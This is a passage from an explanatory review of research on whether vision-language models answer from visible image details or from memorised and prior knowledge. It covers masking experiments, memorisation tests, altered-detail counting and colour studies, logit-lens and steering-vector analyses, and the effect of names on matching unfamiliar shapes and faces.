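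With a short prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.6 on the original photographs from the HECO collection and 16.9 on the masked ones. With a longer prompt that defined emotion in terms of bodily reactions and instructed the model to describe the body parts involved, the score fell only from 34.5 to 31.5. Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 30.6 to 14.3 with the short prompt and from 30.1 to 23.6 with the longer one. A low score after masking therefore does not prove that the remaining cues are uninformative, since the masked photographs still held useful evidence that the models mostly missed until the prompt directed them to it.

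The prompts for masked photographs also included an instruction to disregard the covered area. Of the body parts that the models named with the longer prompt, the share on the head or face fell from 40.6% to 4.7% after masking, while the share on the limbs rose from 17.1% to 50.2%. That instruction alone could have caused part of the shift.

Naming a body part also does not show that the model used it. The heart was the third most common body part in descriptions of the unmasked photographs, although no photograph showed one. The prompt had asked for internal sensations as well as visible reactions. Saim and colleagues also mapped Llama-3.2-11B's attention when it was asked a plain question about the emotion. After masking, the model's attention either stayed on the covered face or shifted away from it, but did not increase on the rest of the body.

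The background stayed visible throughout, so body cues and the setting could both have helped. Covering the whole person in the same photographs would show how much the setting contributed.

### Identity without a face

Body cues can reveal who someone is as well as what they are feeling. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) studied four networks that match photographs of the same person by comparing an embedding of each photograph. The networks do not write text, so they are not vision-language models. They were trained on about 1.9 million images of 4,788 people, often filmed from a distance.

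Metz and colleagues drew a black box over every face that a face detector found. Matching became less accurate on most measures, but the networks could still match many people. The two most accurate networks lost the least accuracy. The test collections included people who had changed clothes between photographs, so clothing is a less likely explanation for the remaining accuracy than it was in an earlier study. That study found that blurring faces made little difference, but people kept the same clothes in five of its six collections.

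The detector missed some faces, so those photographs stayed unchanged. Metz and colleagues assumed that these faces carried little information. If some were still useful to the model, hiding every face would have a larger effect than the one measured.

They then ran the opposite test, giving the networks only the cropped faces. Although the networks had been trained on whole bodies, they could recognise faces to some extent. On one measure, the best of them beat a specialised face recognition network on blurry faces from one collection. With sharper portraits, all four were much worse than the specialised network at finding the right person in a gallery.

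A vision-language model is not trained specifically to match bodies, so it may be far worse at recognising people without their faces. But the results support repeating the recognition check after covering a face, because the model may still recognise the person.

### Memory of the particular image

Covering the whole person removes the body cues, but a model may still have learned which person belongs to which background. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, developed a test for this in image encoders, which are not vision-language models on their own. The encoders were trained without labels to produce similar embeddings for different crops of the same picture. This training rewards linking a patch of background to the object in front of it.

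One of their examples is a photograph of a black swan. From a crop that contains only water, an encoder might suggest a water bird simply because water birds are common in pictures of water. Meehan and colleagues write the chance of naming the swan by such an association as

*P*(object = black swan | crop = water),

taken over all the pictures of the kind that the encoder trained on. If black swans were the only birds in those pictures, the probability would be high and a correct answer would be no sign of memory.

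To measure how well association alone can identify a hidden object, the researchers trained a comparison model that had never seen the test picture. They split ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into three separate sets, then trained one encoder on set A and the comparison encoder in the same way on set B. They took a background crop that did not overlap the object from a picture in set A, and used each encoder to find the most similar pictures in the third set. The labels of those pictures served as a guess at the missing object.

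If both encoders retrieve the right object, the background probably suggests it by association. If only encoder A does, it may have memorised the picture. In one photograph of a dam, the crop included part of a concrete structure, and both encoders retrieved dams. In another, the crop showed only water, and encoder A still retrieved dams while encoder B retrieved sea turtles and submarines.

A difference on one picture could be luck, so Meehan and colleagues also counted the reverse cases, in which only the encoder that had never seen the picture got the object right. For an encoder trained with VICReg, more than 15% of the pictures fell into the "memorised" group, compared with less than 5% in the reverse group. They concluded that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training pictures.

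Their summary measure, the *déjà vu score*, compares accuracy on the fifth of the pictures for which each encoder's guesses are most confident:

score = accuracy of encoder A − accuracy of encoder B.

For VICReg, the memorisation score rose from under 10 points after 250 passes through the training data to over 30 after 1,000. It hardly changed when the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures. Other training methods led to much less memorisation, so a high score for one encoder is weak evidence about another.

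Jayaraman and colleagues adapted the test to CLIP in 2024. As *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes it, they used the caption of a training picture, instead of a crop, to retrieve similar pictures from a public collection. They then checked whether these contained the objects in the original picture, and did the same with a second CLIP model that had not trained on that picture and caption. The pictures retrieved by the first model contained more of the original objects, including some that the caption did not mention. *Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that the test covers only objects, not spatial relationships or visual patterns, and that it needs a public collection similar to the training data. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* called it an open question how to expose this kind of memory in models that write text, such as LLaVA.

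In the chef's case, what the test measures depends on the comparison model's training data. If that data includes other photographs of the man in his kitchen but not this one, a difference between the models points to memorisation of this photograph. If it includes no photographs of him, the difference could also come from general knowledge of him and his restaurant. A famous photograph may also appear on thousands of web pages. If one copy remains in the comparison model's training data, both models may have memorised the picture, and researchers would mistake memorisation for association.

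Outsiders can rarely run this control on a closed model. They would need to know whether the photograph was in the training data, and to have a second model trained the same way without it. Developers seldom publish enough information for either, and most researchers can't afford to retrain a large model. Another company's model is a poor substitute because it may have been trained on the same photograph and will differ in many other ways.

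Researchers can instead use pictures that the model cannot have seen, such as new photographs of the same kitchen. If the model still makes a statement about the new photographs when the person is covered, that statement does not depend on memory of the old picture. If the model makes the statement only about the old picture, memory becomes a more likely explanation, but the new photographs may lack a cue that the old one contained, such as a menu on the wall.

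## Tests that alter a detail, supply a name or compare familiar with unfamiliar subjects

New photographs of a chef's kitchen can rule out memory of an old photograph, but a model may still answer correctly from learned associations about chefs in general. Most chefs wear white, so "white" is the likely answer whether or not the model uses the jacket in the picture. Covering the jacket doesn't show whether the model uses it when it is visible, because covering it removes that evidence. A researcher can instead recolour the jacket green and ask what colour it is. The picture then supports "green" and the learned association supports "white", while the rest of the photograph stays the same.

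Other researchers leave the picture unchanged and either compare subjects the model can recognise with ones it cannot, or supply a name or a clue in words.

### Counting an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed small, countable details in images of familiar things. They gave pumas a fifth leg, chickens a third leg and an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They then asked neutral questions that did not name the subject, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025.

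Every model first identified the subjects of a set of unaltered pictures and gave the usual counts without a mistake. On the 1,392 test images, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy. The table shows the average for each kind of picture and how often the models gave the answer that would normally be right.

| Pictures | Correct answer | Usual but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
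| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi positions | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The optical illusions raise the overall average. Half of them were unaltered, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score 50% on them. The average across the first five rows, which all involve counting parts of something familiar, is 9.2%.

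A model might answer "four" for the five-legged puma because stored knowledge about pumas outweighs the visible fifth leg, or because it misses the extra leg and counts the other four correctly. The answer is the same in both cases because the edit changed the count by only one. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show which explanation is right, since the usual count was also correct there.

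The patterned grids show that a model can get an odd detail wrong without recognising a familiar subject. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks follows a rule in every cell except one. No model could have memorised that cell, yet 43.5% of the answers gave the number that fitted the surrounding pattern.

The models' image encoders did, however, pass on information about the extra legs. Probes trained on the encoders' output counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the problem seems to arise later, in the language model. But the probes might also have detected traces of editing around the added leg, which would not require counting.

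An invented logo would make a good control. If a model correctly counts four stripes on a shoe with an invented logo but reports three on a four-striped Adidas-like shoe, familiarity is the likely cause.

The models did slightly better on yes-or-no questions. When asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were right about all the original pictures and 25.11% of the altered ones. Their balanced accuracy was about 63%, compared with 50% for always answering yes. Some of these questions are debatable. For example, the researchers counted "yes" as wrong when they asked whether a four-striped logo was the Adidas logo.

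Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the altered picture lowered counting accuracy by another two to six points. This fits the idea that models were recalling the usual count, since the name is a second cue to it. The drop may be small because accuracy was already so low. Any extra text might distract the model, so a researcher would also need to test an unrelated word of the same size before attributing the drop to the name.

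An earlier version of the paper reports that telling the models to rely only on the image, or to double-check their answers, raised accuracy by at most two points.

### What removing the background changed

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from the altered pictures and repeated the counting questions. Accuracy on these pictures rose from 17.05% with backgrounds to 38.14% without them. The models had made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures.

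Vo, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that backgrounds encourage models to give the usual answer. When the backgrounds were removed, the share of usual but wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Accuracy rose by just over half as much, because many of the new answers were wrong in other ways. These other errors rose from about 7% of all answers to about 27%. For o4-mini, usual answers fell by 45 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 12.

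Removing the background may have made the subjects harder to recognise or the details easier to count. Weaker recognition would explain why the models gave the usual answer less often, though this is less convincing for the animals, because a puma cut out of its surroundings still looks like a puma. Easier counting would explain the additional correct answers, but not the increase in other errors. Both effects may have contributed.

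The 21-point average also combines tasks that edited the pictures differently. For animals and logos, the researchers used a segmentation model to cut out the object. For flags and other abstract pictures, they used code that either removed the background or changed it substantially. A flag's background is part of its design, so changing it may affect recognition far more than removing the grass around a puma.

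A recognition check on the edited pictures would show whether the models could still identify the subjects. The researcher could also apply the difference-in-differences comparison to backgrounds instead of crops, by removing the backgrounds from pictures of unfamiliar objects with the same number of parts. If accuracy rose as much for these objects, the gain would probably come from easier images.

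### Newer models and people

The five models have since been superseded, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. Models specially trained to count did better, averaging 36.02%, and gave the usual answer less than half as often. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures were hard for them too.

Image-editing tools that let o4-mini crop and zoom for itself raised its score slightly, from 23.18% to 25.08%, but it used them on only 29.66% of the questions. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could have done with a good crop of every picture.

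*CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar test of 16 models with multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Choosing from a list is easier than producing a number, so the difference between 49.5% and 17.05% does not show that models have improved.

In the same test, 77% of the errors on altered pictures were the usual count. *CounterCount* treats this as evidence that the models favoured prior knowledge, since poor counting should produce a wider range of numbers. That argument is weaker when an edit changes the count by one, because a model that misses the edited part will also give the usual count.

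Size alone does not predict whether a model will detect an altered detail. In most of the open model families in *CounterCount*, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual count less often. But Vo, Nguyen and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse.

### A blue strawberry

Tests of colour give very different results from tests of counting. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) changed the hue in pictures of objects with a well-known colour, such as a red strawberry, but kept the texture and shading. They also reversed the usual relative sizes of two objects, for example by showing a fly larger than a strawberry. They tested three open models with about seven billion parameters each.

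They asked two kinds of question about the same picture, one about what it shows ("What color is this strawberry?") and one about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?"). For a blue strawberry, the right answer is "blue" to the first and "red" to the second. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the colour pictures.

| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", altered colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", altered colour |
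|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

Changing the colour hardly affected the answers about "this" object, even though the question named the strawberry and could have prompted the model to recall "red". Errors typically confused similar hues, such as gold and orange. But when the question was about most strawberries, the altered picture made the models less likely to answer correctly. The size pictures gave similar results, with Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the general questions falling from 96.6% to 23.2%.

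The models could also have earned their high scores in the "most, usual colour" column by reading the colour from the picture, so those scores do not prove that they knew the usual colours. Asking the same question without an image would test that knowledge on its own.

### Following the competition through the layers

Golovanevsky and colleagues used *early decoding*, also called the logit lens, to compare the two answers across the models' layers. A model's last step normally turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Early decoding applies that step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, which gives a rough idea of which answer is more probable at that layer.

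When LLaVA-Next was given an image with an altered colour and asked about "most" objects, the usual colour gained probability in the middle to late layers, but the visible colour overtook it near the end. When the question was about "this" object, the visible colour was already well ahead by the middle layers.

This pattern was much less common in the other models. On the "most" questions about colour, one answer overtook the other in 58% of the examples in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. In Janus-Pro, the switches were more often towards the usual colour than away from it. The evidence that the visible colour overtakes the usual one late is therefore strongest for LLaVA-Next. *VLMs Need Words* also points out that early decoding is less reliable in the first layers, because the last step is trained only on final hidden states.

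To change which answer won, Golovanevsky and colleagues constructed a *steering vector*. They gave a model the same altered picture with each question and recorded the hidden state *h* of the last token. The vector is the average difference between the two:

*S* = average of (*h*<sub>this</sub> − *h*<sub>most</sub>).

Adding the vector *S* to the hidden state at several layers pushes the model towards the visible answer, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the usual one. The researchers applied the vectors only to examples that the model had originally got wrong. Pushing towards the visible answer succeeded for an average of 92.5% of the colour examples and 74.6% of the size examples. Pushing towards the usual answer succeeded less often, for 46% to 57% of the colour examples and 28% to 52% of the size examples.

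These results show that the models' internal states can determine which answer they give. The vector *S* could represent "trust the picture" in general, but since it comes from the difference between two questions, it could instead represent whether the user is asking about one object or about most of them. If adding *S* also made a model count the puma's fifth leg when asked how many legs the animal has, it would be more plausible that *S* represents reliance on the picture.

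### Why an extra leg loses and a blue strawberry wins

Several differences between the two studies could explain why their results seem to conflict. Recolouring a strawberry gives a model much stronger visual evidence than adding a leg or stripe, because it changes most of the surface and the model can detect the new colour in many patches. An extra leg or stripe occupies a small area, and the model has to distinguish it from very similar parts and include it in a count.

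The backgrounds also differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for photographs on white backgrounds, while Vo, Nguyen and colleagues placed their altered logos on cars and shoes in realistic scenes. Removing the background raised accuracy on the counting tasks, but only to 38.14%, so this difference may explain some of the gap but cannot explain all of it.

The headline results measure different mistakes. A model that reports four legs on a five-legged puma has described the picture incorrectly, while a model that says most strawberries are blue has relied on the picture when it should have used general knowledge. A single model could make both mistakes, so a finding that models favour visible cues on one question does not refute a finding that they favour prior knowledge on the other.

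The studies also used different models, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the task. A more direct comparison would show one model a picture of a blue puma with five legs and ask what colour it is and how many legs it has. If the model answered "blue" and "four", the difference in accuracy would have to come from the details and the questions, since the subject and the model would be the same.

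Both studies concern familiar kinds of object or well-known designs, not individual people. The results suggest that a model would probably report the right colour for the chef's green jacket. They give less evidence about whether it would notice an extra button, and neither study tests whether recognising the chef by name would change either answer.

### Known and invented faces

Altering a detail creates a conflict between the picture and the model's stored knowledge. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar subjects shows how well a model does when it has no stored knowledge of the subject. The comparison is only fair if the pictures are otherwise alike, but photographs of celebrities usually differ from photographs of strangers in quality, lighting and pose.

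*VLMs Need Words* reports an experiment that avoids much of this problem. The researchers started with photographs of well-known people and computer-generated faces of people who do not exist. They used the same image generator to make four new pictures of each person, varying the pose, lighting, clothes and hairstyle, so any flaws typical of the generator should appear in both groups. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models could not tell them apart by gender or broad ethnic appearance.

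Each question showed a reference face in one image and four candidates in another, and the model had to find the same person. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers separately checked which celebrities each model could name, and counted a person as known if the model named him in at least one of his four pictures. This left only 8 to 11 people per model.

They also measured whether the models' hidden states contained enough information to match the faces. For each layer, they compared the hidden states of the reference face with those of the four candidates and chose the most similar candidate. This probe needs no training. The table gives the best layer's score and the models' direct answers.

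| Model | Answer, known | Answer, unknown | Probe, known | Probe, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2% | 56.9% | 93.2% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9% | 65.7% | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.8% | 32.4% | 61.2% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

All five models matched known faces more accurately than unknown ones. The researchers argue that a model can compare names if it recognises the faces, but otherwise has to compare visual details.

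Probe scores were also lower for unknown faces, by 18.7 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, about the same as the 18.2-point gap in its answers. This suggests another explanation. Models may form more distinctive representations of faces that appeared often in their training data, and these would be easier to match even without a name. The face experiment shows that familiarity helps, but not how much of that help comes from names.

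The same problem affects the artworks. The researchers asked models to find a painting in the same style as another, and counted paintings by the same painter as sharing a style. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0% for painters it could name and 37.2% for others when it reasoned in words. The probe also did better on the painters the model could name, so their styles may have been easier to distinguish inside the model. Gemma-3-4B did slightly better on painters it could not name.

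### Shapes without names

The researchers got clearer evidence when they replaced the faces with either common shapes, such as stars and circles, or random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 99.7% of the common shapes but only 57.1% of the squiggles. The probe matched 86.1% of the squiggles, so the model had much more information than it used.

The model's score on squiggles fell to 37.7% when it explained its steps before answering, while its score on common shapes stayed near 100%. In one example, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B described a "roof-like" structure in both a tangle of lines and one of the candidates, then chose the wrong candidate.

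Early decoding showed names appearing inside the models. In Gemma-3-12B, the hidden state at one part of a star decoded to approximate words such as "triangle" and "pointed" before it decoded to "star". A picture of the singer Jungkook produced his name and then "BTS", his group. Part of a squiggle produced "legs". Recognition can therefore bring a name, and even a fact about the person, into a model's visual tokens when the task is only to match pictures.

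The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B to name ten of the squiggles, using tasks that did not involve matching shapes between two images. Some versions learned ordinary words such as "brick", some human names such as "John", and others random strings. The table shows how often the models then matched the squiggles correctly.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
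| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary words | 86.0% | 50.5% |

All the names helped, including strings that meant nothing to the models before training. After learning ordinary words as names, Qwen3-VL-2B explained one of its choices by calling both the reference and the matching shape a stack of bricks. The improvement after training is stronger evidence for the role of names than the comparison of faces, because the shapes stayed the same.

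But training also gave the models more practice with those shapes. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the probe became more accurate, so training had improved the hidden states as well as the model's use of labels. A useful control would train another copy on the same pictures with the names shuffled each time, so that it saw the shapes just as often but could not learn a stable name for any of them.

Models can also learn to compare shapes that have no names. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on matching squiggles, and it then scored 98.7% on squiggles it had never seen. It also did well on mazes, which were not in its training, and its accuracy on unknown faces rose from 41.1% to 60.4%. Poor performance on unfamiliar subjects is therefore partly a result of training, and does not mean that the model lacks the necessary visual information.

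Crop tests could use the same approach to create familiar subjects instead of searching for them. A researcher could generate faces of invented people and teach the model the names and jobs of a randomly chosen half. Any difference between the halves in a later crop test would be much easier to attribute to what the model had learned. The difference might not match the effect of recognising a real celebrity, who may have appeared in thousands of the model's training images and in far more of its training texts.

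### When a supplied name helps

Writing a name into the picture made counting less accurate in tests by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues. But supplying a name often improved answers about stored facts in tests by Cohen and colleagues and by Min and colleagues. A name makes such facts easier to recall, which helps when the question asks for one but can mislead the model when the picture shows an exception.

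If a model fails a crop test, a researcher can name the subject and ask the question again to check whether the model knows the fact. To find out which visible detail would have let the model recognise the subject, the researcher can supply a clue instead of the name.

### A small detail can carry the identity

Min and colleagues inserted text into a model's written reasoning. Adding a distinctive clue raised the rate of correct identifications by 13.3 points, while adding another general description raised it by 2.1 points. An AI model proposed the clues, and the researchers removed any that gave away the answer or were not visible in the picture.

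They tested the clues on subjects that a model had identified correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so the model could recognise these subjects, but not reliably.

The clues' advantage is partly a result of the design, because each clue had to be informative enough to identify the subject and the descriptions did not. The clues were also words, so the experiment does not measure the effect of covering the keys in the painting of Saints Peter and Paul. But it shows that adding more description helps much less than adding the right detail. A crop that keeps 90% of a picture may therefore remove nearly everything that identifies its subject, while one that keeps 5% may still show enough to identify it.

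In an example from Min and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B was given an overhead image of the Dead Sea. It called the lake the Sea of Galilee because of its shape and mistook the rectangular evaporation ponds at the southern end for a channel. After training that rewarded it for mentioning such clues, it identified the ponds and named the lake correctly. Cropping off the southern end would remove only a small part of the lake, but that part contains the clue the trained model used. A tight crop of the ponds might still be enough to identify the lake, even with most of it missing.

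The training raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 2.3 points on pictures with a known clue and by 1.5 points on the rest, which is some further evidence that the clues matter. The difference is small, and the model may also have learned to inspect details more carefully in general. Only 30.4% of the pictures in this test had a clue that passed the filters, so recognising many subjects may depend on combinations of less distinctive features. For these subjects, a single small crop may not be enough, and covering one detail may change little.

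Mentioning a clue also does not prove that a model used it. A different training method, which rewarded visual descriptions in general, led the models to mention clues more often than training on correct answers alone did. Yet it did not clearly improve their accuracy on pictures that contained clues. To find out whether the keys affect recognition, a researcher should therefore cover them and repeat the recognition check, even if the model mentioned them in its reasoning.

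The same method can help a researcher choose crops of the chef. Suppose he has a distinctive tattoo on his forearm. The researcher can first describe the tattoo to the model in writing, without the photograph, and ask whose it is. If the model names him, the researcher can then compare two crops of the same size, one with the tattoo and one without, that show equal amounts of his jacket and kitchen. If the model recognises him and gives his job only when the tattoo is visible, the answer probably depends on his identity, because a tattoo that identifies him need not suggest that he cooks.

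A tattoo of a chef's knife would be a poor choice for this test, because it could also suggest his job to a model that had never seen him.
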